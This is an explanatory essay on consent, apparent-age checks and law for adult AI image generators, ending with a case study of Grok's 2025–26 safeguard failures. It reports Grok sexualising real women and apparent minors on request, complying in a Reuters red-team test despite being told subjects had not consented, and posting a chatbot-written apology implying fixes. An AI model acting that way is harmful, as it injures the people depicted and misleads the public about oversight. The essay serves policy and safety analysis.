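A licence for one use should never carry over to another. An actress who licenses her replica for a perfume advertisement has not agreed to appear nude, even if her contract defines "promotional content" broadly. A company with both an ordinary and an adult mode should ask for consent again, on a separate screen, before using anyone's likeness in the adult mode.

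### Scenes with two people, twins and the dead

If a picture shows two real people, both have to consent, and each should agree to appear with the other. A performer who allows scenes with an invented partner has not agreed to one with a colleague. The service should check both faces in the generated picture and block it if either is missing or a third real person appears. If one performer later withdraws consent, the service should delete the picture even if the other objects. The performer who objects would lose a picture, but keeping it would leave the other in a sexual scene against their will.

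An identical twin may be able to pass the face comparison with photographs of her sister, and her own passport won't reveal the substitution. Taking the reference photographs live mostly prevents this, because the service then holds pictures only of the woman in front of the camera. Her sister may still be unhappy about explicit pictures that acquaintances will mistake for her. As with any lookalike, the sister shouldn't have a veto, but the service should refuse prompts that add her name, workplace or tattoo.

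The dead cannot consent. The families of Robin Williams and George Carlin objected to Sora videos of them, and OpenAI temporarily blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after what it called "disrespectful depictions", according to CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*. It's uncertain whether the EU's ban protects dead people, since it refers only to a "natural person". An adult service has no good reason to test the ban's limits and should refuse to make sexual content of dead people.

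A performer who licensed her replica and then died is a harder case, because she may have wanted her family to have the income. But she can no longer withdraw her consent, and her heirs can't know how she would have felt about each new picture. The licence should end at her death unless she chose in advance to extend it, and any extension should have an end date.

### When someone withdraws

The European Data Protection Board says that withdrawing consent must be free and as easy as giving it. A company that takes consent through a website can't require a phone call during office hours to withdraw it. Any pictures the company made before the withdrawal were still made lawfully, but it must stop using the person's data and delete whatever it has no other legal ground to keep.

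For a generator, that means deleting the reference photographs, the face embedding and the pictures on its servers, including those in other users' accounts. If the company trained its main model on her photographs, it can't easily remove them. It should train a separate add-on model for each performer, so that it can delete that performer's file.

Once a customer has downloaded a picture, nobody can take it back. The Canadian woman's video was still resurfacing in 2020, five years after she first asked for its removal. A service should explain this limit to performers before they agree, because a promise that they can "withdraw at any time" may otherwise mislead them.

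Paying a performer in advance can make it harder for her to withdraw consent. Suppose a company pays her $10,000 for a year, and she withdraws after a month. If she has to repay money she has already spent, she may feel unable to leave, and the Board treats such costs as a sign that consent was never free. Paying her monthly or for each picture avoids this problem, because she would lose only future income by withdrawing.

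### Storing passports beside sexual images

A consent file can connect a performer's legal name and passport to explicit pictures of her. If it leaks, a stalker who knows only her stage name may learn who she is and where she lives. EFF, a digital-rights group, raised similar objections to section 2257, which requires producers to keep copies of driving licences and often to disclose a home address. The suspected leak of identity documents at Discord suggests that such leaks are a real risk.

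The company could delete everything after the check and keep only a note that the performer had passed. That would protect her from a leak, but it would leave little evidence if Joanne later said that someone had impersonated her. An inspector would also have to take the company's word for every check. Under the Board's guidelines, a company should keep only what it needs to show that the person consented. After the pictures stop, it should keep that proof only as long as a legal duty or possible legal claims require.

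The best compromise is to split the records between two companies. An outside identity-checking company would hold the performer's name and document details under a random number. The generator's maker would hold the pictures, the agreement and the same number, and the two would combine their files only for a dispute or an inspection. A thief who broke into one company would then get only part of the record. Someone might still recognise the performer in a stolen picture, but her address would not be stored with it. The identity company should also work for banks and other ordinary businesses, so that appearing in its files does not link a person to adult content.

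American record-keeping rules may limit this separation. Section 2257 requires producers to keep records that identify each performer, either at their premises or at another place that regulations allow. A company can still encrypt these records and keep them off the servers that store the pictures.

With these precautions, the need for proof outweighs the risk of storing it. The performer chooses to enrol and can compare that risk with what she expects to earn. People who never enrol don't have to give the company anything.

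The agreement should also state what happens to the files if the company closes or someone buys it. In *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, OpenAI promised to delete users' data permanently after any final period for exporting it. An adult service should make that promise before it collects any passports, and should bar any buyer from using a performer's likeness without asking her again.

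## Keeping people who look under 18 out of the images

A performer who enrols with a service can prove her age with a passport, but an invented figure has only an apparent age, and many laws use that apparent age. A figure that looks 15 still looks 15 even if the user asked for a woman of 25 or the drawn character is captioned as 300 years old.

Apparent age is also imprecise. People estimate the same face differently, so "looks 18" can only mean something like "most people would guess 18 or more". Software approximates that judgement and adds errors. A service that allows every figure with an estimated age of 18 or more will let through many who look 16 or 17, so it has to set its limit some way above 18.

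### How far above 18

Suppose a program's estimates are wrong by three years on average, which is typical for real faces. If the errors follow a bell curve and are as often too high as too low, their standard deviation is 3 × √(π/2), or about 3.76 years. The share of figures with apparent age a that the program judges to be under 18 is then:

Φ((18 − a) / 3.76)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The generator makes mistakes too, so a figure intended to be 21 may look 17 or 26. The last column below assumes the generator also misses the intended age by three years on average.

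| Intended age | Judged under 18 if the figure looks its intended age | Judged under 18 if the generator misses too |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 50% | 50% |
| 21 | 21% | 29% |
| 25 | 3% | 9% |

Some of the figures counted in the last column do look under 18. On these assumptions, 21% of the figures intended to be 21 years old would look like minors, compared with 3% of those intended to be 25 and fewer than one in a thousand of those intended to be 30. A service can therefore get part of its margin by adding an older age to every prompt. Extreme errors are more common in practice than in a bell curve, so the service still has to check the resulting images.

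The rest of the margin goes into that check. The next table uses the same three-year error.

| Estimated age needed to pass | Figures who look 17 that pass | Figures who look 21 that the check blocks | Figures who look 25 that it blocks | Figures who look 30 that it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 40% | 21% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 21 | 14% | 50% | 14% | 0.8% |
| 25 | 1.7% | 86% | 50% | 9% |

An age check on users involves the same trade-off, but an adult who is wrongly rejected has to find a document to prove their age. An image service can replace a rejected figure with an older one in a few seconds, so a wide margin causes much less inconvenience.

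### What six generators drew when asked for adults

In *Systematic Analysis of the Unintentional CSAM-Generation-Potential of Text-to-Image Models*, Göller and Steinebach (2026) tested how often image generators depict minors unprompted. They work at Fraunhofer SIT, a German IT security institute that is part of the research centre ATHENE. ATHENE (2026) reports that they generated 400,000 erotic images with six widely used generators, using prompts that explicitly specified adults. All six produced figures that age-estimation models classified as minors, and the share was as high as 36%. It was highest for two open-weight models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image.

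Because software did the classifying, some of those "minors" may have looked like adults to a person. Let q be the share of images that an age estimator flags and m the share that really look under 18. Let t be the share of those minors that the estimator catches, and f the share of adult-looking figures that it flags by mistake. Then:

q = t × m + f × (1 − m), which gives m = (q − f) / (t − f)

A comparable estimator gives an idea of plausible error rates. HKHLR's *High-Accurate Age Estimation for Minors* describes a thesis program, built for investigators of child abuse material, that was off by 1.27 years on average and sorted people into age groups with a balanced accuracy of 0.90. If the estimators in the German study caught 90% of minors and wrongly flagged 10% of adults, a flagged share of 36% would mean that about 33% of the figures really looked under 18. If they instead wrongly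 flagged 20% of adults, the true share would be about 23%.

Error could explain the whole 36% only if the estimators mistook more than a third of adult-looking figures for minors. That could happen if nearly all the figures looked about 19, because even a good estimator often judges a 19-year-old to be under 18. It is much less likely if the figures looked 25, because the estimators would have to judge them more than five years too young on average. So the worst result is probably evidence of a real problem, even if 36% is too high. Smaller shares would be weaker evidence, because estimators with a 10% false-alarm rate could flag 10% of a generator's images even if none of them showed a minor.

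ATHENE's announcement states outright that the generators produce sexualised images of minors. Göller and Steinebach's own phrase, persons "classified as underage", is more exact.

The researchers recommend leaving words such as "teenager" out of prompts and entering "child" and "minor" as negative descriptors, which tell the generator what to keep out of the picture. The advice about "teenager" makes sense because, even if a user means a 19-year-old, most of the pictures from which a model learned the word probably show someone younger. A hosted service shouldn't leave this to its users. It can reject or replace such words and add the negative descriptors to every request itself.

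These measures make underage figures less likely but can't rule them out. Because of the study, anyone who now builds an adult service on one of those six models will find it difficult to claim they couldn't have foreseen such a figure, which matters under the European Union's ban.

### American law: from Ashcroft to Anderegg

Criminal law treats three kinds of image differently: altered pictures of real children, realistic pictures of invented children, and drawings. US law distinguishes them most sharply, since its courts allow a ban on child pornography mainly because making it harms a child.

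In 1996, Congress extended the federal ban to any image that "appears to be" of a minor. The Supreme Court struck down that wording in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* in 2002. The government had argued that virtual images encourage offenders, help them groom children and make it harder to prove that a picture shows a real child. The Court replied that no child is abused to make a virtual image, and that the state may not ban lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech. The wording would also have covered films in which young-looking adults play teenagers. The challengers had not contested a separate ban on altering a picture of an identifiable child, so the Court left it in place.

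Congress tried again in 2003. It banned computer-generated images that are "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor, but a defendant can answer most such charges by proving that no actual minor was involved. It also created an offence covering obscene images of minors, including drawings and cartoons, whether or not the child exists. That category is narrow, because an obscene image has to appeal to a prurient interest in sex, be patently offensive by community standards and lack serious value.

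That second offence is the basis of the best-known American case about an AI generator. In 2024, the Justice Department charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of obscene images of invented minors and with sending some to a 15-year-old boy. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed the possession charge, relying on *Stanley v. Georgia*, a 1969 decision that lets people keep obscene material in their own homes. The government appealed the dismissal to the Seventh Circuit. The charges of producing the images and sending obscene material to a minor remained.

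Even a final victory for Anderegg on possession would do little to help a company, because the 1969 decision protects a person's private home, while a hosted generator makes images on its own servers and sends them to customers. A jury would also still have to decide whether an image of an invented figure depicts a minor, judging from its appearance alone.

### British law: the impression an image gives

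In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 treats a "pseudo-photograph", an image that looks like a photograph, in much the same way as a real one. The image counts as showing a child if the predominant impression is that the person is under 18, even if some of the physical features are an adult's. A user's claim that the figure is 25 therefore doesn't affect whether the picture is illegal. A service that checks only the face could still produce illegal images, because the body, clothes and setting also contribute to the impression.

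Drawings come under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which uses the same impression test but forbids a narrower range of images. An image is forbidden only if it is pornographic and grossly offensive, and either shows certain acts or focuses on certain parts of the body.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, applied both acts to AI images from one dark-web forum in 2023. According to The Decoder's *Experts report alarming rise in AI-generated child pornography content*, 12 analysts spent 87.5 hours on 11,108 images that the charity considered potentially criminal, or about 28 seconds per image. They classified 2,562 as criminal pseudo-photographs and 416 as criminal under the 2009 act. Trained analysts therefore rejected nearly three quarters of the images preselected for them, so a company shouldn't expect an automatic filter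 to separate criminal images from legal ones exactly as the law does.

### German law: when the provider could be liable

German law has separate offences for material that shows children under 14 and young people from 14 to 17. heise online's *Abuse images via AI* reports a state justice minister's complaint that merely producing such images with AI could go unpunished. This gap may matter little in practice, because saving a picture counts as possessing it. Fraunhofer SIT's *Unabsichtlich KI-generierte Kinder- und Jugendpornografie* warns that even people who make such an image by accident risk prosecution if they save or share it. In April 2026, prosecutors in Baden-Württemberg charged a 59-year-old man from Karlsruhe with creating highly realistic abuse images with AI. OECD's *First Prosecution for AI-Generated Child Abuse Images in Germany* (2026) describes these as the first German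 charges of this kind.

*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines whether prosecutors could also charge the people behind the generator. Two cybercrime prosecutors and two legal scholars separately analyzed a scenario in which a user makes realistic CSAM, then varied the details and settled their disagreements. They concluded that the user is the main offender, but whoever is legally responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding and abetting. Under German law, only individuals can commit crimes, so in a company that person would normally be its legal representative.

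The offence requires intent, which can include consciously accepting the risk but not mere carelessness. An adult generator's stated purpose includes nudity, which can help a prosecutor prove intent. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues therefore recommend that models meant to generate nudity come with a thorough evaluation of the CSAM risk and strong safeguards.

Good moderation is the provider's best protection, because a provider whose state-of-the-art safeguards reduce the risk to a level that criminal law tolerates is unlikely to be aiding and abetting. The safeguards have to be current when the user gets access. A downloaded model therefore has to meet the standard at the time of download, even if the maker published it years earlier. A hosted service gives access with every request, so the company has to keep its filters up to date.

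Some measures that may look like safeguards give providers little protection. A ban on CSAM in the terms of use can serve as evidence that the provider foresaw the problem and accepted it. A ban that nobody enforces deserves no credit, but this seems harsh on a company that does enforce its ban. Hosting the service abroad does not help, since Germany can prosecute these offences even if no German is involved and everything happens elsewhere. Restricting the generator to drawings removes only part of the risk. A user who makes an artistic image with no intention of spreading it commits no offence, but the provider can't tell what the user intends.

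Storing and sharing images can add to a provider's liability. A company that unknowingly stores a user's illegal images is not liable for storing them, but it has to act without delay once it learns of them. If it knowingly lets users share them, it may be helping to distribute them, and if it sells them, it may become a main offender itself. A company that runs a public gallery will find it hard to claim that it didn't know about the images. In December 2025, BzKJ, the German agency that protects young people from harmful media, put a site with an image generator, a gallery and a forum on its restricted list. BzKJ noted that users had posted messages telling others to stop making child pornography, but decided that these messages did not sufficiently distance the site from the material.

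No court has tested the risk described in the analysis. Other lawyers might read the law differently, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no criminal case against the provider of a generator. They do cite a 1998 case in which a Munich court gave the German head of the internet provider CompuServe a suspended two-year sentence because customers had reached such material through the service. A higher court overturned the verdict the next year.

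| | Altered picture of a real child | Realistic picture of an invented child | Drawing or cartoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Illegal | Illegal to produce or distribute if obscene; a court has protected possession at home | The same obscenity offence applies |
| England and Wales | Illegal | Illegal, judged by the impression it gives | Illegal to possess if it meets the narrower test of the 2009 act |
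| Germany | Illegal | Illegal to distribute; possession is also an offence, at least if the figure looks under 14 | Depends mainly on whether the user intends to spread it |

### When the person shown is an adult

How old someone looks matters most for invented figures, but it can also matter for real adults. The 2011 EU directive behind the ban covers anyone "appearing to be a child", but allows member states to make an exception if the person was 18 or older. A 23-year-old performer who looks 17 could rely on such an exception for an ordinary photograph, but it is less certain that she could for a generated picture, in which the model may have made her look even younger. In England, a court would judge a generated picture by the impression it gives, so proof of her age might not help her.

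A service should therefore run the apparent-age check on pictures of enrolled performers too. This will sometimes be unfair to an adult who has proved her age and given her consent. The service can reduce the unfairness by choosing reference photographs in which she looks older and regenerating any picture that fails the check, but it may have to turn away a few performers.

### The dispute over margins

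The case for a wide age margin is that blocking a figure who looks 22 only deprives a user of one picture, while allowing one who looks 16 produces an image that several countries criminalize. Because the figures are invented, blocking one doesn't stop any real woman from using her own face.

Critics can reply that sexual images of people aged 18 to 24 are lawful, and that a limit of 25 removes most of them. They can also object that many grown women are short, slight or small-breasted, and that treating those traits as signs of childhood implies that these women's bodies are indecent. When users ask for characters who look like themselves, the service would refuse some users much more often than others.

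Ethnicity can have a similar effect. In the American tests of age checks, one program passed far more of the girls born in East Africa than of those born in East Asia. If a service used that program on its pictures, it would probably block too many East Asian women and let through too many East African girls. A single wide margin would block even more East Asian women and still let some East African girls through. Götzinger and Frick (2026) report in *When Synthetic Faces Fail* that the existing image collections for training age estimators have significant demographic biases, which are one likely source of such differences. They trained 199 add-on models, each for one age and sex, to draw faces that could fill the gaps, but found limits to the approach.

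A service can reduce this unfairness by measuring its block rate for each group and asking the generator for somewhat older figures where too many are blocked. This is better than narrowing the margin for everyone, which would let through more figures who look like minors. The service should also require a higher estimated age for groups whose ages the program tends to overestimate. Users could then get adults of every build and background, though few who look 19. That loss seems acceptable for a general adult service, because software, moderators and courts are least able to judge images of people who look barely adult.

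Drawings need separate treatment because an age-estimation program trained on photographs may give meaningless ages for cartoon faces. If a company can't show that its check works on drawn characters, it should offer only photorealistic ones or have people review the drawn characters before users can put them in sexual scenes.

### Testing without committing a crime

The most direct test of these safeguards, requesting forbidden images and counting how many get through, could be a crime each time it produces one. The tester would have made the image and might also possess it, and sending it to a colleague for a second opinion could count as distribution. Göller and Steinebach found that even a test that asks only for adults can produce such images.

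Testers can avoid some of this by separately measuring how well an estimator judges apparent age on clothed portraits and how well a nudity filter works on adults. In *Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Accurately Depict Age?*, Novikov, Vranka and colleagues (2025) requested ordinary portraits, such as selfies, of people of 212 nationalities at 30 ages between 10 and 78. A company could test the estimator in the same way, using portraits for every age from 14 to 30. It would need a panel of people to estimate the ages, since an invented face has no true age to check against. The weakness of splitting the task is that a model may draw people as younger or older in sexual scenes than in portraits.

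Another option is to test with a harmless substitute, such as a child wearing glasses, which Creţu and colleagues used to test the removal of children from training data. According to Koltermann, Creţu argues that such substitutes let researchers attack a safeguard "in an ethical and legal manner". Substitutes are good for comparing methods, but a company can't use them to measure its filter's actual miss rate.

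Researchers are also trying to examine models without generating images. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) proposes a way to assess whether someone has specialised a model for harmful material, and *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) applies the idea to the files of add-on models. The UK's AI Security Institute supported the second project. A site that hosts other people's models could use such a method to screen uploads. The method would be less useful for an adult generator that was not specialised for abuse but sometimes draws a figure who looks 16.

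Some tests still require actual child sexual abuse material, and governments have begun to allow them. But the EU's exception for authorised testing depends on each country's law to provide a defence, and prosecutors can still bring charges under other laws. German law, for instance, exempts some handling of such material for official or professional duties. A company's own testers would want a prosecutor's opinion before relying on that exemption, and a team working in several countries would need one in each.

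In November 2025, the British government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can produce CSAM, non-consensual intimate images and extreme pornography. Authorisation gives testers more certainty than a defence they can raise only after they have been charged. It also lets the state set conditions, such as secure storage, prompt deletion and support for staff who view the results.

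Small companies may find it hard to meet such conditions. They could instead send their models to an authorised organisation, if enough of these organisations exist to keep up with new releases. Until then, a small adult service will probably have to test with portraits and substitutes, and should set a wider margin to allow for what those tests can't measure.

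## How safeguards failed at Grok and other generators

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, has a rule much like the one an adult generator needs. Its owner, Elon Musk, said that Grok was "supposed [to] allow upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", roughly what an R-rated film shows, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. xAI's terms of service allow for "sexual situations" but forbid "causing harm or engaging in abusive activity". Yet around the start of 2026, anyone on the social network X could ask Grok to put a stranger in a bikini, and Grok would publish the picture beneath her own post.

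### From "spicy" mode to the January block

xAI introduced a "spicy" mode in August 2025. It let people make adult content, including full nudity, on Grok's own website, according to the timeline in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). Grok also has a public account on X, which xAI owns. Users could tag that account beneath any post and ask for a changed version of the photograph, and the account posted the result as a public reply. Requests to undress people this way became more common after August and escalated throughout December.

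On 28 December, Grok's account posted an apology for sexualised images of two girls it said were between 12 and 16. A few days later, it said in a reply, "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok is generating sexualized images of real women on X* (2026) points out that the chatbot wrote this reply, not a person. A language model can produce a plausible apology whether or not an engineer has found a fault, so these posts are poor evidence of what xAI knew or was doing.

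Use of the feature rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. The New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days up to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

On 8 January, X limited the account's image generation to paying users. Verified users accounted for 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users carried on as before and nobody subscribed to get access, the number of images would have fallen by 78%. AI Forensics complains, fairly, that X "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". A payment record may make an abuser easier to trace, but the woman in the photograph was no better protected against subscribers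 than before.

About a week later, X said it would no longer let anyone use the account to make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". It also promised further restrictions in places "where such content is illegal", but did not name those places.

### How many images, and of whom

Three groups measured the wave of Grok images. AI Forensics published first, on 5 January. For *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the group collected 20,000 of Grok's images without filtering for content and had a Google model classify them. A manual check of 100 images agreed with the model's results. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, published larger estimates on 22 January.

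| | AI Forensics | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 25 December to 1 January | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000, posted from 1 to 7 January | 20,000, chosen at random |
| What counted | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | Women in images that an AI model judged sexual | People in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual |
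| Share that counted | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | None | At least 1.8 million of 4.4 million | About 3 million of 4.6 million |

The two totals differ by 1.2 million, in large part because the Times counted only women, while CCDH also counted men and children. In AI Forensics' sample, 81% of the images of people in minimal attire showed women. If the same was true of CCDH's three million, about 570,000 of them did not show women. CCDH's slightly larger pool of images accounts for perhaps another 100,000. The remaining half a million or so is probably because CCDH used a broad definition, which includes any swimwear, and the Times estimated conservatively. The estimates are therefore compatible, and Grok probably published around two million sexualised images of women in a week and a half.

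The figures for children are much less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. Sampling error alone puts the range at about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more error. In a manual review covering a slightly earlier period, AI Forensics found 30 images of girls and young women in minimal attire who appeared to be 18 or younger. That rate would give about 7,000 in CCDH's pool of 4.6 million images.

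Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of CSAM. This overstates what CCDH measured, because the figure is a central estimate, not a minimum, and includes children in swimwear, which the law may not treat as CSAM. Even the low end of that estimate would be a terrible result for a product with any check on apparent age.

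None of the three groups established whether the people shown had agreed. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes this about CCDH's analysis. Some users, including Musk, did ask for pictures of themselves, but there is good indirect evidence that most of the sexualised edits were unwanted. Bouchaud found that 95.3% of posts tagging Grok were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. These shares cover questions to the chatbot as well as requests for images. The Guardian reported a smaller study that looked at requests directly, in which a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin examined about 500 posts. Nearly three quarters asked for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added.

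Most of the people in the pictures were not famous. Google's model recognised a public figure in only 6% of AI Forensics' sample, most often a politician, a footballer or Musk. Blocking a list of celebrities would have stopped almost none of the other pictures.

### Which safeguards were missing

AI Forensics says that straightforward requests worked on Grok, and words such as "bikini" and "clothing" were common in the prompts it collected. A prompt check that looked for requests to change what a person was wearing would have caught a large share of those prompts. X either had no such check or had set it to let these requests through.

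The Grok account also had no rule against editing a picture of a person at the request of someone other than the poster. X could have enforced one, because it knew which account had posted each picture and which was asking for the edit. The rule would be a weak test of consent, since people post pictures of their friends and an abuser can repost a stolen photograph. But it would have stopped the typical case, in which a man replied to a woman's photo of herself and asked Grok to alter it, and it would have cost almost nothing to run.

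Checking the finished images before posting them would also have helped. AI Forensics sorted 20,000 of them with a ready-made commercial model, so xAI could have run a similar check. Around half of the account's images showed people in minimal attire, which xAI should have noticed within hours if it was monitoring them.

Staffing may explain some of these gaps. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents first reported by The Washington Post and cited by Vergnolle. An outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year.

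The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the dangers of their services every year, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three risk reports assessed Grok. On protecting minors, the reports focused mainly on checking users' ages and keeping children away from unsuitable material, which does not protect a child whose photograph an adult uploads. One report called the spread of CSAM a "low risk item". AI Forensics adds that X acknowledged generative AI as a significant source of risk but did not name Grok.

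The abuse came to light because the account published everything it made. This was worse for the women, whose followers could see the pictures, but it let outsiders count the images. Nobody outside the company can count the images made by a generator that returns them privately.

### X against the app and the website

The January measures had a clear effect on X. About half the images in Bouchaud's sample from the turn of the year showed people in minimal attire. By 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10%, according to AI Forensics. The paywall is unlikely to explain this fall. For that, subscribers' share would have to have been this low all along, and everyone else's about 65%, to give the earlier average. More plausibly, X had already begun filtering when it announced the block. Conger and colleagues report that under the new rule, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still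 put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

The block did not extend to Grok's app and website, where users could make more explicit sexual images in private. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. Some depicted politicians, and others showed people who might be minors. The group passed the material to French regulators and to an organisation that handles reports of CSAM. It did not report how many real people were depicted, and xAI's rules allowed nudity of invented adults, so the finding doesn't show how often the safeguards failed.

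Reuters ran a more useful test. Nine of its reporters, six men and three women, sent Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They falsely told the chatbot that the pictures showed friends, colleagues or strangers who had not agreed. Because everyone pictured was taking part in the test, it harmed no one.

In the first round, from 14 to 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporter had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, the reporter had said the picture would be used to degrade them. In the second round, on 27 and 28 January, Grok produced 29 images in 43 attempts.

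The success rate fell from 82% to 67%, but Reuters could not tell whether anything had changed at xAI. With so few attempts, a difference that large would occur by chance at least one time in ten. Either rate is far too high for a service that prohibits abuse. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or sexual acts, so the test doesn't show how Grok handles such requests.

Grok failed at the easiest kind of screening. The user stated in the prompt that the person had not consented, so the company can't argue, as companies often can, that it had no way to know. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests, so the technology to refuse them was already in common use.

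Grok's refusals were not very reassuring either. It called the request inappropriate in only seven of the 24 attempts that failed. In other cases it gave no reply, returned a generic error or drew different people, who were apparently AI-generated. Reuters could not always establish why.

xAI repeatedly sent a stock reply, "Legacy Media Lies", when asked about the results. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) found that the new measures blocked some of the more obvious requests but were still easy to get around. If the filter treated men differently, that would be a design mistake, because X's stated rule covered "real people" of either sex.

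### Private people and celebrities

Researchers told Wired that, by the middle of 2026, the filters xAI had added since January appeared to have reduced the nudification of real people, IBTimes UK reports. Such images had become noticeably rarer on X, and users of Reddit and deepfake forums were complaining about the stricter moderation. Their complaints are decent evidence that the filters hinder abuse, but don't show how often the filters fail.

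Wired reviewed hundreds of public links on Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of famous women, including a member of the US Congress. Some showed full nudity or sexual acts. Some were photorealistic, and others were animated or obviously synthetic. xAI did not answer Wired's questions, but the material soon disappeared from the site.

Those numbers don't give a failure rate, because Wired searched for such material and most creations on the site are private. The site also doesn't show when users made each item, so some may be older than the filters. Henry Ajder, who has studied deepfakes for nearly a decade, still concluded that Grok did not meet the standard of other mainstream tools.

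A filter aimed at edits would explain the difference between the two groups, because it has no photograph to inspect when a user asks for a film star by name. xAI either had no check for names or faces, or had one that failed often enough for reporters to find dozens of examples.

One of the people in the videos was Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk. She sued xAI in January over explicit deepfakes of her, and Wired found a Grok video on X of her dancing in a bikini. If users made the video after she sued, the company failed to protect someone whose face and objections it already knew. A face-matching gallery limited to people who have complained would be small enough to search with few false matches.

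xAI's rule for invented adults was not holding either. Musk had spoken of upper-body nudity, but Wired found fully explicit videos of what appeared to be synthetic women. No real person is harmed if they really were synthetic. Even so, a company that can't keep to the simpler limit of its own policy, which a program can check from the picture, is unlikely to do well at recognising real people.

### Who is responsible for the pictures

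On 3 January, Musk wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. xAI has kept to that position in court. *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes cases in three US states in which the company denies responsibility, arguing that users generated the images.

A woman from Wisconsin alleges that someone used Grok to make explicit images of her from a school graduation photograph taken when she was 14. A group in Tennessee is suing over naked images based on school photos. If these allegations are true, the missing safeguard was a check on the apparent age of the person in the uploaded photograph, which would have detected a request for nude images of a child. Another plaintiff, an abuse survivor in California, alleges that xAI trained Grok on images of her abuse. That would be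 a failure to screen the training data, which filtering users' requests could not have fixed.

xAI's argument is strongest where a user has worked hard to defeat a safeguard. The person who makes an abusive picture has chosen to do it and deserves punishment, as British law now provides. But the argument is weak for what happened in January. Grok generated the images, and its own account published them in answer to plain requests. AI Forensics argues that since nobody had to circumvent anything, the provider cannot claim the misuse was unforeseeable. The European ban now applies a similar test, although it came too late for the January images and seems to leave out many of them, such as those of women in bikinis. AI Forensics objects to that limit too, and gives the example of an edit that removes a Muslim woman's hijab.

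xAI also sued Minnesota over a state law that would make it liable whenever a user succeeds. Whatever the courts decide, the episode has become expensive. IBTimes UK reports that SpaceX told potential investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities tied to Grok. This is more than it would have cost to employ a large safety team for many years.

### What the investigations have found

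Several governments acted within days. Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines blocked Grok, then lifted the blocks after xAI introduced restrictions. India ordered X to review Grok's technology and governance and report back, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January, and 35 state attorneys general wrote to ask how xAI would prevent such images. Malaysia and Indonesia acted before X announced its block on editing images of real people and may have hastened it, but none of these measures established what had gone wrong.

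The British regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. It had not reached a provisional finding by 14 October, when it last updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom announced in February that it would run its own tests in February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled. The October update includes no results from such tests.

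Ofcom did identify a fault in a different safeguard, X's age check for pornography. In certain circumstances, users who had not proved their age could see material the check was supposed to block. The problem emerged only because Ofcom could demand evidence from the company. X fixed it at once. Ofcom then dropped that part of the case for the time being, without making a finding, to concentrate on X's duties to protect people from illegal content.

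Ofcom's investigation covers X but not Grok's own app and website, where the filters were weakest. Ofcom (2026) explains that the Online Safety Act generally doesn't cover images a chatbot makes without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with one another on the service. For pornographic images, the Act only requires the service to keep children from seeing them. Ofcom therefore said in February that it could not investigate the stand-alone service for creating illegal images, but was still considering whether to investigate xAI's age checks. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's privacy regulator, is separately investigating whether xAI used personal data lawfully and built in suitable safeguards.

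The European Commission began its case on 26 January to assess whether X properly examined and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The case was still undecided in early December, Vergnolle writes, and European regulators are under intense American pressure to scale back enforcement of the Digital Services Act.

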